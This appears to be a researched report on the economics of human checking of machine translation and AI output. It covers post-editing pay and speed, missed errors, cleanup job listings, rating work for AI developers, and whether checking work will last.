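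The draft's title refers to "non-human translation output", which clearly includes text from language models. The 2017 edition covers "full, human post-editing", but the scope in DIN's *Translation services* omits the word "full". If the final version also omits it, agencies may find it easier to present lighter checking as work that meets the standard.

### How post-editing spread

ISO registered its standard for post-editing, the correction of machine translations, as a project in 2012, when machine translation was much less fluent than it is now. At TranslateMedia, the agency that Terribile studied, linguists post-edited about 24 million of the study's 90 million words (26%) between January 2019 and June 2021.

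Translators rarely chose to do post-editing, the work of correcting machine output. Lesznyák cites a 2021 survey of 150 professionals by the Hungarian agency Hunnect. Of those who had post-edited, 78% had done it because the agency they worked for told them to use machine translation, and 14% said it was their own decision.

In the European surveys, machine translation's share of the work then rose from about 23% in 2022 to 40% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025. About 10% of respondents used language models in the 2024 survey, and 43% of freelancers did a year later. But in 2024, respondents rated AI translations as similar to or slightly worse than the best conventional machine translation, so better drafts are unlikely to explain all of the early growth. Clients' greater willingness to accept machine output probably mattered too.

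Standard human translation fell from 41% of the services clients requested from agencies in 2021 to 31% in 2022, though ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. Technical writing, multimedia and other services made up the difference, so post-editing did not simply replace the lost translation work. Post-editing accounted for 12% of requests in 2022 and 16% in 2023.

Recent figures for post-editing's share of translators' work range from under a quarter to about 40%. *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) from August and September 2024. Post-editing made up an average of 23.5% of the translation work of the 381 people in the analysis. A third did none, and 18% said it was more than half of their work.

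The translation agency GTS surveyed 212 freelancers in many countries for *The State of Machine Translation Post-Editing (MTPE) in 2025*. A third said that more than half of their projects involved post-editing, or correcting machine translations. GTS published only ranges, but taking the middle of each gives an average of about 40% of projects. Three quarters of respondents said their involvement in post-editing had increased over the previous two years.

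According to 樊, China's 2026 translation industry report also puts post-editing at about 40% of tasks. If people do some work on every task that software doesn't complete alone, post-editing makes up more than half of the tasks that still involve a person (40 out of 70). These are not shares of translators' income, because the report counts tasks, and a task can be anything from a product label to a 300-page contract. The report also found that 99.1% of professional translators work with machines in some way, but that figure doesn't measure how often they do.

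These surveys differ partly because different groups of translators answered them. ITI members had been translating for 20 years on average, and 36% of their work came from direct clients, who often want something other than cheap post-editing. The European figure of more than 50% also includes translators who consult machine translation on their own initiative and charge the client their normal rate.

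### Paying by the word, by the hour or by the edit

Agencies usually pay for post-editing at a discount on the normal word rate, by the hour, or according to how much of the draft the post-editor changes. The payment method determines whether the agency or the post-editor loses money when the draft is bad.

In a hypothetical example, a translator paid ITI members' median agency rate of 7.5 pence a word would earn £150 for a 2,000-word text, or £30 an hour if the work took five hours. For post-editing the same text, the agency could pay 4.5 pence a word (a 40% discount), £30 an hour, or 7.5 pence for each word the post-editor changes and 3 pence for each word left alone.

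| Machine draft | Time needed | Discounted word rate | Hourly rate | Pay by amount of editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 10% of words changed | 3 hours | £90 (£30 an hour) | £90 (£30 an hour) | £69 (£23 an hour) |
| Bad, 50% of words changed | 5 hours | £90 (£18 an hour) | £150 (£30 an hour) | £105 (£21 an hour) |
| Few errors but hard to find, 10% of words changed | 5 hours | £90 (£18 an hour) | £150 (£30 an hour) | £69 (£13.80 an hour) |

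With a discounted word rate, the translator bears the whole risk of a bad machine draft. If the translator accepts the job before reading the draft, a bad one cuts hourly pay by 40%. An hourly rate moves the risk to the agency, which may respond by limiting the hours it will pay for. The translator also no longer benefits from working fast.

Paying by the amount of editing protects translators when the draft is obviously bad, but underpays them when the errors are few and hard to find. In the Spanish example, adding the missing "no" takes three characters, including the space, while correcting the name of the service takes about 20. But the missing "no" is the worse error, and finding it means reading the original carefully. Checking a page takes work even if nothing needs changing.

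Terribile tested this kind of payment by comparing the speed of real jobs with their edit distance, a measure of how many characters the linguist had changed. She found no strong correlation. In an article for other linguists, she asks agencies to stop basing pay on edit distance. She calls the practice unfair and warns that it may encourage translators to make unnecessary changes.

The amount of editing also depends on who does it. In Escribe and colleagues' data, documents received between about 6 and 55 edits per 100 words, but one linguist handled the two documents with the fewest edits and another handled the other five. The drafts came from different translation systems, so their quality may have differed, or one linguist may have changed more. An agency that pays by the edit also can't easily tell whether a draft was bad or the post-editor was thorough.

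### How much faster is post-editing?

Terribile's study is the best available evidence on speed because it covers real jobs by 879 linguists in 11 language pairs. Post-editing was 66% faster than translation on average, ranging from 130% faster for English-to-French jobs to 7% slower for English-to-Swedish jobs.

A discount leaves hourly pay unchanged if it equals the percentage of time saved. A translator working 66% faster than normal finishes a job in 60% of the normal time (1 / 1.66), so the break-even discount is 40%. The table applies the same calculation to other discounts.

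| Cut in rate | Speed needed to keep the same hourly pay | Hourly pay at the average gain (66% faster) | English to French (130% faster) | English to Swedish (7% slower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | +49% | +107% | −16% |
| 30% | 1.4 times | +16% | +61% | −35% |
| 50% | 2 times | −17% | +15% | −54% |
| 70% | 3.3 times | −50% | −31% | −72% |

These results probably make post-editing look better than it is. TranslateMedia chose jobs for post-editing partly by how well the machine handled that kind of text, and the chosen texts were often well structured and repetitive. Most were marketing material, so legal and medical work was largely untested.

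The software also stopped counting after two minutes without activity, so it missed longer periods of research. Suppose 1,000 words take two hours to translate, plus half an hour of research. At 66% above the normal speed, post-editing takes 1.2 hours, but the research still takes half an hour. The whole job then takes 1.7 hours instead of 2.5, which is only 47% faster.

Averages can mislead even within one language pair. English to Polish post-editing looked 18% faster than translation on average, but only because of a few extremely high speeds, at least one of which was clearly a recording error. In the other 89% of jobs, post-editing was 4% slower. A translator who accepted a 30% discount on those jobs would have lost about a third of their hourly pay.

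The speed gain also varied in smaller studies that Terribile cites. Post-editing was 60% faster than translation for German to French financial texts, but only 9% faster for German to Italian ones. For a novel, it was 36% faster.

Terribile's data end in 2021, and newer systems may leave less to correct. But post-editing won't necessarily become much faster, because a careful post-editor still has to read both texts. Lesznyák found that for translation students, the main advantage of post-editing was saving typing, followed by having a draft to work from. The students had both advantages from the start of their course, which may limit how much training can speed up the work.

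Post-editors' hourly earnings can differ greatly from the average depending on how well they know the subject. In *Poll* (2026), a discussion on the translators' website ProZ, a post-editor with 20 years in one field reported often managing 1,500 to 2,500 words an hour in that field, but sometimes only 400 to 700 outside it. At 5 cents a word, that is $75 to $125 an hour within the field and $20 to $35 outside it. These speeds are one person's estimates, but *QE4PE* (2025), a larger experiment, also found big differences between individuals. Its statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it accounted for which translator was working on which sentence, but only 41% when it didn't.

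### The subtitler whose rate fell by 70%

Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times in an interview on FT中文网 that a big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video but cut the rate to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. That is one of the steepest reported cuts, and a subtitler would have to work 3.3 times as fast (5 / 1.50) to earn the same per hour.

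For a 40-minute episode, the fee drops from $200 to $60. If translating it from scratch took ten hours, the subtitler earned $20 an hour and would now have to finish in three hours to earn the same rate. At TranslateMedia's average gain, the episode would take about six hours and pay $10 an hour. Even at the 130% gain for English to French, it would take more than four hours and pay less than $14 an hour.

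AVTE estimates that a translator needs to translate 245 minutes of video a month to cover household costs. If the rates used in that estimate fell by 70%, the translator would need about 817 minutes to cover the same costs.

The comparison with TranslateMedia is rough, since nobody there was working on subtitles. Machine translation may save more time on subtitles than on marketing copy if the dialogue is simple, or less because a subtitle also has to fit the screen and the time available. But subtitling would have to be very different from TranslateMedia's work for the average gain to reach 3.3 times. Čermoch's figures also describe only one agency, which may not be typical.

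Another translator in the article, who works on legal, financial and academic texts in Spanish, English and Estonian, said agencies in her field had cut per-word rates by about 50%. A post-editor would need to work twice as fast to earn the same hourly income. That is possible in some language pairs, but the average speed gain is much smaller.

### Missed errors and mental effort

Several translators told the Financial Times that post-editing was more tiring than translating. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, called it "two or three times harder" because he has to examine both texts closely. Another described the strain of rushing to protect their hourly pay without letting any errors through.

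This does not contradict the speed data, because an hour of post-editing can produce more words and still be more exhausting. It is also difficult to test, because researchers can time a post-editor and count the changes but can measure mental effort only indirectly. Terribile cites studies in which mental effort was sometimes only weakly related to the time taken or the number of changes.

The errors that post-editors miss are better evidence that the work requires sustained concentration. In the experiment by van Tellingen and colleagues, eight experienced translators post-edited news and biomedical texts by four methods. With plain post-editing, they fixed only 62.5% of the planted errors. Each translator handled two texts per method, with two planted errors in each, so they fixed 20 out of 32 and missed 12. (The paper prints larger counts, but they don't match its own percentages.)

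When the software highlighted suspicious words, the translators fixed 29 of the 32 planted errors (about 91%). But the researchers had added highlights by hand wherever the software missed a planted error. If it had marked only 11 of the 16, and the translators had fixed the unmarked errors at the same rate as in plain post-editing, they would have fixed about 82%. The rate could be lower still if people pay less attention to unhighlighted text.

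Highlights did not make the translators faster on average, and three of the eight said false alarms slowed them down. When suggested corrections were added, six thought they were working faster, but the recorded times showed no clear gain. In *QE4PE*, highlights sped up editing into Italian but made little difference for Dutch. On biomedical texts, two thirds of the translators who used highlights worked more slowly than without them, some at half the speed.

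Subject knowledge also affects how many errors remain. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared experts in language technology with a group of translators, linguists, teachers and students. Both groups corrected French machine translations of research abstracts on language technology. On the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, uncorrected machine errors made up 14% of all annotated items for the experts and 30% for the other group.

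Those percentages also count changes to text that was already correct. The language specialists left about 37% of the machine's errors untouched (131 of 358), and the experts left about 19% (68 of 353). The experts had an unusual advantage, because the researchers encouraged them to edit translations of their own papers. There were only four language specialists, and not all of them were professional translators. But the language specialists made fewer changes and left more errors, which is another reason not to treat a small number of edits as a sign of a good draft.

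In the ITI survey, translators who did more post-editing reported lower general wellbeing and less control over their work, and saw their pay as less fair. The strongest link was with job fit, as they were less likely to feel that the work used their skills. But they were more positive about translation technology and the usefulness of machine translation. Respondents rated the statement that they enjoyed post-editing at an average of 2.36 on a scale from 1 to 5.

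The survey can't show that post-editing caused the dissatisfaction. Translators with more direct clients felt they had more control and fairer pay, and were less willing to take post-editing. Relying on agencies may therefore make translators unhappy about their bargaining position and also lead them to do more post-editing. Following the same translators as their share of post-editing rises would help separate the effect of post-editing from the effect of relying on agencies.

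### The argument over discounts

Agencies have a reasonable case for paying less per word. Crossley argues that machine translation raises productivity, shortens delivery times and lowers costs, while human expertise remains essential for quality. ISO says in the introduction to its standard that clients can also translate material they would otherwise leave untranslated. Agencies also have to compete with others that offer machine translation. A moderate discount can benefit both sides. At TranslateMedia's average speeds, a post-editor who accepted 30% less per word would have earned 16% more per hour.

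That gain helps the translator only if they can fill the time saved with other paid work. For the 2,000-word text, a 40% discount keeps hourly pay at £30 but cuts the fee from £150 to £90. The translator needs another two hours of work to make up the difference, and many translators report having less work than before.

Translators also object that agencies overestimate the quality of the drafts. In the GTS survey, 66% said that machine translations were acceptable but needed significant edits, and 21% called them poor. Only 13% said the quality was usually high. (All 212 respondents answered this question, including the 25 who had never post-edited, so some of the opinions are second-hand.)

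About half of respondents to the GTS survey said they gave no discount for post-editing. Most of the others took 10 to 30% off, and some took off as much as 50%. At TranslateMedia's average speed, a 10 to 30% discount is below the break-even point, but this isn't true for the language pairs where post-editing saved little or no time.

These answers may understate how common and how large discounts are. GTS is an agency, so a freelancer who hopes to work for it has good reason not to admit accepting half the normal rate. Only 6% of the 3,300 translators it contacted replied. A translator who offers no discount can also take a job at a lower rate set by the agency. Almost half the respondents said AI and post-editing were significantly influencing what clients expected to pay.

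The ITI survey didn't cover discounts, but just over a quarter of respondents felt they earned a fair rate for their experience, and about half did not. Those who did more post-editing were less likely to consider their pay fair, although the survey's other links with post-editing were stronger.

Low rates may also change who does the checking. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refused post-editing and that less skilled people were taking their place. The ITI survey also found that willingness to post-edit began to fall after about ten years in the profession. On a five-point scale of willingness, the institute's fellows averaged 1.97 and its affiliate members 3.00. If experienced translators are better at spotting fluent sentences that are wrong, driving them away with low rates will let more of those errors through. Some companies now deliver machine translations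 without any post-editing because they are increasingly satisfied with the output.

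## Who is paid to check AI writing and images?

Two kinds of buyer pay people to check AI output. Businesses, often small ones, hire freelancers for AI cleanup, which means repairing text or images the business made with AI. Companies that build AI models pay for rating work, in which people judge or correct a model's output to help improve it. Cleanup is growing quickly from a low level, and made up about 2% of new listings on Freelancer.com between August 2025 and June 2026. Some freelancers say a repair can take as long as starting again. Much less is known about the size and pay of rating work, and no reliable measure exists of how many displaced writers and translators have moved into it.

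### What the two kinds of buyer ask for

A common cleanup job is fixing a client's AI-generated logo that has fuzzy lines or garbled lettering. Lisa Carstens, an illustrator in Spain, told NBC News in 2025 that fixing such logos had become much of her work, according to Al-Sibai's *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched*. Some logos need only small corrections, while others need a complete redraw that still follows the shapes of the AI version.

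Some writers are paid to rewrite articles and web pages that a chatbot has drafted. Kiesha Richardson, a freelance writer in the US state of Georgia, told NBC that rewriting AI-generated content made up half of her jobs. She cuts overused words such as "delve" and also does her own research, because chatbots often leave out details that readers need. Programmers do similar repairs, and one interviewed by NBC had fixed a company's chatbot that gave wrong answers and leaked details of its own system.

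Cleanup resembles post-editing, but a translation agency plans from the start to pay someone to correct the draft, while a cleanup client may have hoped not to hire anyone. Carstens said some clients arrive angry because they couldn't get the job done with AI alone.

According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, Freelancer.com chief executive Matt Barrie told the Guardian that AI cleanup work often comes from small companies and entrepreneurs. They make a first version with AI and then run into problems they can't solve. Barrie added that preparing that version for commercial use can take as much time and money as the AI saved.

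In rating work, the buyer wants a judgement more than a finished text. A rater might see a request for a product description in Japanese and two answers from a model, then choose the better answer, mark any errors and explain the choice. The developer can use thousands of these judgements to train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. An artist might compare two images in the same way, or label what an image contains, a task the industry calls annotation.

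Freelancer's *FY25 Business Update* (2026) lists several projects that the company managed for large customers in 2025, including evaluating AI responses in English and Japanese, transcribing audio in 26 languages, annotating images in Hebrew and recording voices for AI training. Translators have the language skills for some of these tasks, but many other speakers of those languages could do them too.

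Demand for cleanup depends on how much AI content businesses want to publish and how bad it is, while demand for rating depends on how developers choose to train their models. Demand for rating could therefore fall sharply even while businesses publish more AI content than ever.

### How many cleanup jobs are there?

The most widely quoted figures come from a September 2026 Guardian article. Freelancer.com told the newspaper that cleanup listings had risen 87% to 10,760. Upwork reported that "AI remediation" jobs, its name for fixing AI output, had risen 70% in a year. Fiverr said searches for "AI cleanup" services had grown more than twentyfold between 2023 and 2026.

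The 10,760 listings cover the 11 months from August 2025 to June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. It is less clear which periods the 87% rise compares, but on either of two readings the growth amounts to a few thousand listings worldwide. If it compares this total with the previous 11 months, listings rose by about 5,000, from about 5,750. If it instead compares the monthly number at the beginning and end of the period, and the rise was steady, listings went from about 680 in August to 1,280 in June. That adds up to about 3,300 more than if they had stayed at August's level.

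Comparing this total with all new listings over the same months shows how large a share of the site's work it is. Edison Investment Research, which analyses the company, gives the number of new projects for the last two quarters of 2025. *A mixed picture* (Thompson, 2026), another Edison analysis, gives the number for early 2026. The figure for the final quarter below is an assumption.

| Period | New projects on Freelancer.com |
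|---|---|
| August and September 2025 | About 114,000 (two thirds of the quarter's 171,000) |
| October to December 2025 | 142,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 150,000 |
| April to June 2026 | About 150,000 (assumed to match the previous quarter) |
| Total | About 556,000 |

Cleanup listings were about 1.9% of the total. The figure for the last quarter is an assumption, but any figure between 120,000 and 180,000 would still give a share close to 2%.

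The share of jobs that involve cleanup depends on how Freelancer defines a listing. Freelancer's *Humans Strike Back* (2025) reports over 251,000 jobs posted in the second quarter of 2025, but Freelancer (2025) told investors it had 171,000 new projects that quarter. If the cleanup figure comes from the broader count, the share is closer to 1.3%.

Freelancer.com found the cleanup listings by searching for phrases such as "correct AI", "AI hallucination" and "AI error". This search will miss clients who ask for a logo to be redrawn without mentioning that AI made it. It may also include jobs that aren't cleanup, such as fixing an error in an AI program. The growth rate may partly reflect a change in wording, because clients who used to write "fix my text" may now write "fix my AI text". Graphic design was the most common category among the listings, followed by video editing, proofreading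 and content writing.

Cleanup listings grew while the site as a whole shrank. Clients posted about 64,000 fewer projects from October 2025 to March 2026 than in the same six months a year earlier. That drop is at least 12 times the increase in cleanup listings over the whole 11 months.

AI didn't necessarily cause this decline. Freelancer's *Group GMV up 30.9% to A$574.6m; revenue down 12.1%* (2026) blames the marketplace's poor results in early 2026 on lost search rankings, payment failures and a new login check that drove away returning customers. Thompson adds that AI-generated search summaries probably reduced traffic too. Freelancer paid for Thompson's analysis, and most of these explanations suit the company because it can fix the faults. Whatever the cause, freelancers on the site had fewer jobs to apply for, and cleanup work made up for only a small part of the loss.

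The money involved is also modest. The average project on Freelancer.com was worth $414 in early 2026, a figure that includes work for large companies and freight jobs. If every cleanup listing had led to a hire at that price, clients would have spent about $4.5 million over the 11 months, enough to pay about 110 people $40,000 each before the site's fees. The true amount is probably lower, because many listings don't lead to a hire.

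Competition for these jobs is probably strong. Projects on the site drew an average of 54 bids in 2025. If cleanup listings drew as many, at most one bid in 54 would win, on average.

Freelancer also publishes larger figures for AI work, but they don't measure how much people earn from checking AI output. AI-related jobs made up around 5% of the value of work on the marketplace in 2025, and AI development work made up about 7.4% in the second quarter of 2026. The company describes this work as helping customers set up AI tools and reorganise their operations around them, so little of the money is likely to go to illustrators who fix hands in AI images or writers who check facts in AI text.

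### Why the growth rates say little about size

Upwork's 70% increase could be a rise from 100 jobs to 170 or from 10,000 to 17,000. Without the number of jobs, we can tell only that this kind of work is growing while total posts on Upwork have been falling.

The Fiverr figure is the weakest of the three. Few people had reason to search for "AI cleanup" in 2023, when most businesses had barely started to use AI, so even a modest number of searches in 2026 would produce a huge growth rate. For example, a rise from 50 searches a month to 1,000 is twentyfold. The figure also covers three years. If growth was even, searches multiplied by about 2.7 each year, which is still fast but less startling.

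Not every search leads to an order, because some people who search find the prices too high and others are freelancers checking what their rivals charge.

Fiverr has reported an even larger increase in demand for developers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Demand grew by nearly 18,000% in early 2025. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* points out that this partly reflects how few such jobs there had been. For example, 18,000% growth from 10 orders would bring the number to 1,810.

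These companies also have a reason to publicise the trend, since it suggests that AI creates freelance work. In July 2025, Freelancer announced a surge in creative jobs under the headline "Humans Strike Back". In early 2026, it had 18% fewer new projects than a year earlier. Creative jobs could have grown even as the total fell, but the announcement was a poor guide to how much work the site would offer overall.

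### Translation on Upwork in September 2025

Upwork (2025) reported in October that demand for translation and localisation had grown by 29% in a month. It said businesses wanted people to correct "workslop", AI-made work that looks finished but has little substance. Demand for sales and marketing copywriting grew by 12%, and demand for quality assurance testing by 9%.

According to a footnote, the figures compare new contracts in the United States from 1 to 24 September 2025 with those from 1 to 24 August. August is a holiday month for many businesses, so some of the rise may happen every year. The report gives no figure for September 2024 to check this.

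Part of the rise is also due to an extra working day. The August dates contained 16 American working days and the September dates contained 17, excluding Labor Day. Adjusting for this reduces the rise to about 21% in translation and about 5% in copywriting. The adjustment is approximate because clients also hire at weekends.

Translation is a small category on Upwork, so a few large clients could also noticeably change the figures. If American clients had started 1,000 translation contracts in August, one company hiring 290 translators for a project in September would have produced the whole 29% increase.

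Upwork also chose which categories to mention. Its October report (2025) highlighted a 30% rise in customer service and technical support, and its November report (2025) highlighted a 48% rise in language tutoring and interpreting. Neither gives a figure for translation. Among dozens of categories, a few will grow by 30% in almost any month, so a report that picks out the fastest growers can make the market look strong even when total demand is flat.

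Translation job posts on Upwork fell by 20% over the whole of 2025, according to the data company Vollna. Vollna counted posts and Upwork counted American contracts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But translation work could still have done well in September and declined over the year as a whole.

Even if the growth had lasted, it wouldn't show that clients were buying corrections, because the contracts were for translation and localisation of any kind. Upwork's evidence on workslop, or low-quality AI work, comes from separate research by BetterUp, a coaching company. In that research, 40% of employees had received such work from colleagues, and each case took an average of two hours to resolve. 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable* appears to describe the same research, a survey of 1,150 workers. Employees who fix their colleagues'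 work themselves don't create jobs for freelancers.

### What cleanup pays and how long it takes

Disputes over pay usually begin with the client's estimate of how long the work will take. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, told the Guardian that a client offered him around $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book. The client expected each one to take about 15 minutes. Van Linda, who charges $65 an hour, turned the job down.

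The offer of $500 for 14 pictures would have been generous if the client had been right about the time. The table shows what it works out to per hour.

| Time per picture | Total time | Effective hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.5 hours | $143 |
| 30 minutes | 7 hours | $71 |
| 1 hour | 14 hours | $36 |
| 2 hours | 28 hours | $18 |
| 3 hours | 42 hours | $12 |

Van Linda would have had to finish each picture in about 33 minutes to earn his normal rate. Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor who freelances on the side, spent two to three hours fixing each card in an AI-generated tarot deck whose figures had extra fingers or two left feet. The deck had roughly 100 images, so the job took 200 to 300 hours, or at least five weeks of full-time work. At Van Linda's rate, the job would cost $13,000 to $19,500.

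A client might underestimate the work of correcting an AI image because the error can look small. An extra finger takes up very little of a picture, but removing it can mean repainting the hand and whatever it holds, then matching the light and style of the rest. In a set of pictures, a character should look the same on every page, so changing one picture may require changing others.

Carstens gave a similar account of logos. When a client wants a full redraw that stays close to the AI version, the work often takes her longer than designing a logo herself, because she has to make the existing shapes work instead of choosing ones that are easy to draw and reproduce.

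Richardson said that companies pay less for cleaning up AI text because they assume it is quicker and easier, but that it often takes as much mental effort as writing her own. Someone who receives a chatbot's draft may have to trace every claim before deciding which ones to keep, whereas a writer who researches an article already knows where each fact came from.

These interviews can't show what repair work pays on average, because freelancers who fix a logo in 20 minutes for a good fee have less reason to complain to a journalist. The logos that Carstens found easy to fix suggest that such jobs exist. Upwork found that earnings per contract in generative AI and creative production fell by 13% in a year, which would be consistent with low fees for repairs, but that category covers much more than repairs.

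As in post-editing, a freelancer on a fixed price bears the risk that a bad draft will take longer to fix. An hourly rate shifts that risk to the client. At $65 an hour and two hours a picture, fixing the children's book pictures would have cost $1,820, and at that price the client might have preferred to pay for new drawings.

Van Linda stopped accepting cleanup jobs in late 2025 and says people unhappy with their AI images have since come to him for hand-drawn work. A count of cleanup listings would miss these commissions, even though clients wanted them because the AI output wasn't good enough. McConnell has also turned down jobs, and once told a client that an image was "too" slop to fix.

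Richardson has colleagues who won't work with AI at all, but she takes jobs that involve it because she needs the income.

### Rating work for AI developers

Freelancers often get rating work through an intermediary. A developer that needs thousands of judgements in several languages may pay a contractor to find raters, distribute the tasks and check the results. Freelancer.com does this through its business for large customers. The company says AI-related projects led early demand at an office it opened in Bengaluru in 2025. In early 2026 it was winning more customers for AI data services, though some deals were still pilots.

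A count of job posts can miss most of this work, because hundreds of raters may work under one contract between a developer and a contractor without any of them having answered a public advertisement.

The World Economic Forum (2026), using data from the job site LinkedIn, lists data annotators among the new jobs that AI has created. This confirms that employers recruit for this work, but the job title covers very different tasks. One annotator might draw boxes around cars in photographs, while another might compare two translations of a contract.

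Upwork's monthly reports suggest that demand for this work is unsteady. In the first report, for August 2025, data labelling, data annotation, image annotation and fact-checking were among the ten AI-related skills that American clients hired for most. All four dropped out of the top ten in September and were still absent in October and November.

That could mean one or two large projects ended, or Upwork changed how it sorted skills. Demand didn't vanish. Upwork's category for AI and machine learning, which includes annotation and labelling, grew by 15% in October and 16% in November. But the category also covers programmers who build AI models, so its growth may have brought little extra work for raters.

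None of these reports gives raters' hourly pay or the length of their contracts, and without both, readers can't judge whether the work can replace a lost income. At $30 an hour, which sounds better than what many translators earn from post-editing, a rater who worked 20 hours a week for three months and had no work for the rest of the year would earn only about $7,800.

Even a regular job in this field can be short-lived. Nicholas Bennett, the book translator who joined the Meta contractor Covalen, faced losing that job two years later.

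### How many displaced writers and translators moved into checking?

Bennett moved from translation to AI training, and Richardson moved from writing articles to rewriting those produced by a chatbot. These individual cases don't show how common such moves are. Yiu, Seamans and Raj found that established copywriters and translators were especially likely to enter new categories of work after ChatGPT's release, but a new category could be anything from rating AI answers to managing social media.

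The number of cleanup jobs limits how much lost work they could have replaced. Freelancer.com's 10,760 cleanup listings come to about 32 a day. Zhu, Tyson and Hui estimate that by April 2024, the daily number of ordinary posts on the same site had already fallen by about 600 since ChatGPT's release. Even if every cleanup job had gone to someone who had lost work, these jobs could have replaced only about 5% of that daily loss. Graphic design is the largest category of cleanup, so writers and translators would have got less work than the total suggests.

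No similar limit exists for rating work, because so much of it is never publicly listed. A researcher could make a first estimate from the contract histories that Siddiq and Zhang collected from Upwork, by counting how many freelancers who earned most of their money from writing or translation in 2022 later took annotation or AI evaluation contracts. That count would leave out people who closed their Upwork accounts and those who, like Bennett, went to work directly for a contractor.

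## Will the checking work last?

Some checking work will probably last, mainly where mistakes are expensive, but software is starting to take over the routine part. It can already repair many machine translations, though it still misses errors and changes sentences that were fine. There are signs that beginners are finding it harder to enter translation. Few studies have tested whether years of checking make a freelancer less skilled.

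### Rajpal's argument

Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, makes the pessimistic case in four steps:

1. Clients produce a first version with AI and hire freelancers to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work.
2. Freelancers build their skills mainly through paid jobs, so a writer who spends the day removing a chatbot's errors gets less practice at writing.
3. Clients think almost anyone can do corrections, which pushes pay down further.
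4. As models improve, they leave less to correct, and eventually software does the correcting too. Freelancers who have spent years on repairs then have neither their old craft nor a new one worth paying for.

This is a position paper for a workshop and presents no new data. It relies partly on interviews that Rajpal has not yet published.

The first step is well supported in translation, where agencies pay less per word for post-editing, although a fast post-editor can still earn more per hour. Rajpal also cites experiments by Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, which found that people paid workers less for using AI. Rajpal argues that this penalty should be largest for correction work, because the checker contributes none of the original ideas. That is a guess, since the workers in those experiments had used AI themselves and were not correcting a client's draft.

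Rajpal calls translation a "completed precedent", but so far checking work there has only grown. Post-editing went from a fringe activity to a central one while machine translation was improving. The best sign that this work could shrink comes from China, where software now completes nearly 30% of translation tasks alone.

### Do checkers lose their skills?

The closest evidence on the second step comes from *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, including Rajpal, 2026), which surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. It found that freelancers decide what to learn by looking at what clients want. One learned to collect data from websites automatically because so many clients were asking for it. If clients mostly ask for corrections, freelancers will probably get better at correcting and neglect their other skills.

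Twenty-five of the 71 freelancers mentioned relying too heavily on AI or losing skills. One wrote of "depending on AI for tasks I used to do confidently". But 30 said AI helped them learn. The study probably overstates that benefit, because it accepted only people who had already used AI to learn new skills. The worries about lost skills were about the freelancers' own use of AI, not about being hired to fix AI output that someone else had generated.

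They also practiced outside paid work. About 59% worked on new skills at least weekly, and nearly half spent two to five hours a week on it. They had difficulty proving to clients what they had learned, and some took courses mainly for the certificate. Correction work could make writing skill harder to prove, because a corrected article is poor evidence of how well the person who corrected it can write.

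Researchers could test the second step by asking translators of similar experience to translate a text unaided, and to do so again two years later. If those who had mostly post-edited did worse than those who had mostly translated, Rajpal would be right about the loss of skill.

### Can beginners still get in?

Translators have usually learned to spot errors by doing simpler jobs first. The theoretical paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of a "missing junior loop", in which AI takes the entry-level work that would have trained the next generation of experts.

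In Quebec, Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators whether AI had affected their willingness to supervise student placements. The question applied to only 48 people. Of these, 13 were no longer willing, 10 were less willing, 18 felt the same and 7 were more willing. Placements matter in Quebec because a degree can lead to certification only if it includes one.

Some of the 23 reluctant supervisors may have too little work to share. European surveys also show slight signs that fewer translators and agencies want interns, but the surveys' organisers say there isn't enough data yet to call it a trend.

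Student numbers in Canada have fallen too. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a Radio-Canada report from May 2023 on the University of Ottawa's suspension of translation programmes. The report came out less than six months after ChatGPT's release, so the problems there probably started earlier. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest using wage subsidies to keep placements available. One Canadian scheme covers up to half the cost of employing a young person for 6 to 16 weeks, or up to 70% at a non-profit. This would help students finish their training, but they would still need jobs afterwards.

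Tianyi, one of the Chinese translators profiled in the article on 虎嗅网, trained as an interpreter when novices could still get work at small forums and factory negotiations. She now works in another field. Trade-fair work for novices now pays only 300 to 500 yuan a day. Xia Tian, another translator in the article, finished a master's degree in 2023, joined a drug company as a translator and moved into compliance. He still earns 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year from translating on the side. Some newcomers may now be getting into translation through knowledge of an industry rather than through simple jobs.

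The evidence for illustrators is weaker. British creators' organisations expect AI to reduce the number of entry-level jobs, but their surveys of lost commissions don't show how many would have gone to beginners. A yearly count of artists who get their first paid commission would be more useful.

A shortage of beginners could help the people who already check translations. Many translators are near the end of their careers, and if few replace them, those who remain could charge more. Pay would keep falling, as Rajpal predicts, only if demand for human checking shrank faster than the supply of people able to do it.

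### How corrections become training data

When a post-editor restores a missing "no" in a Spanish sentence, the agency gets a pair of texts, one wrong and one right. A developer can use thousands of such pairs to train a model to make similar corrections, or to recognise which drafts need them.

Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, did the second of these with data from the translation company LILT. They took machine translations from client projects and the versions human reviewers had corrected. They trained a quality estimation model to score the corrected version above the machine draft, and to predict how closely a draft would match its correction. The model became markedly better at telling the two versions apart.

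Training the software took only 10,000 scored examples and 5,000 pairs. If those 15,000 segments averaged 15 words and the post-editors earned 4.5 pence a word, the corrections cost about £10,000. An agency could then run the software on millions of words.

*Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (Yamada, 2026) argues that translators should have a say in this use of their work and a share of the proceeds. Most agency contracts give the agency or its client the right to reuse translations, so the translator's original fee covers any later reuse.

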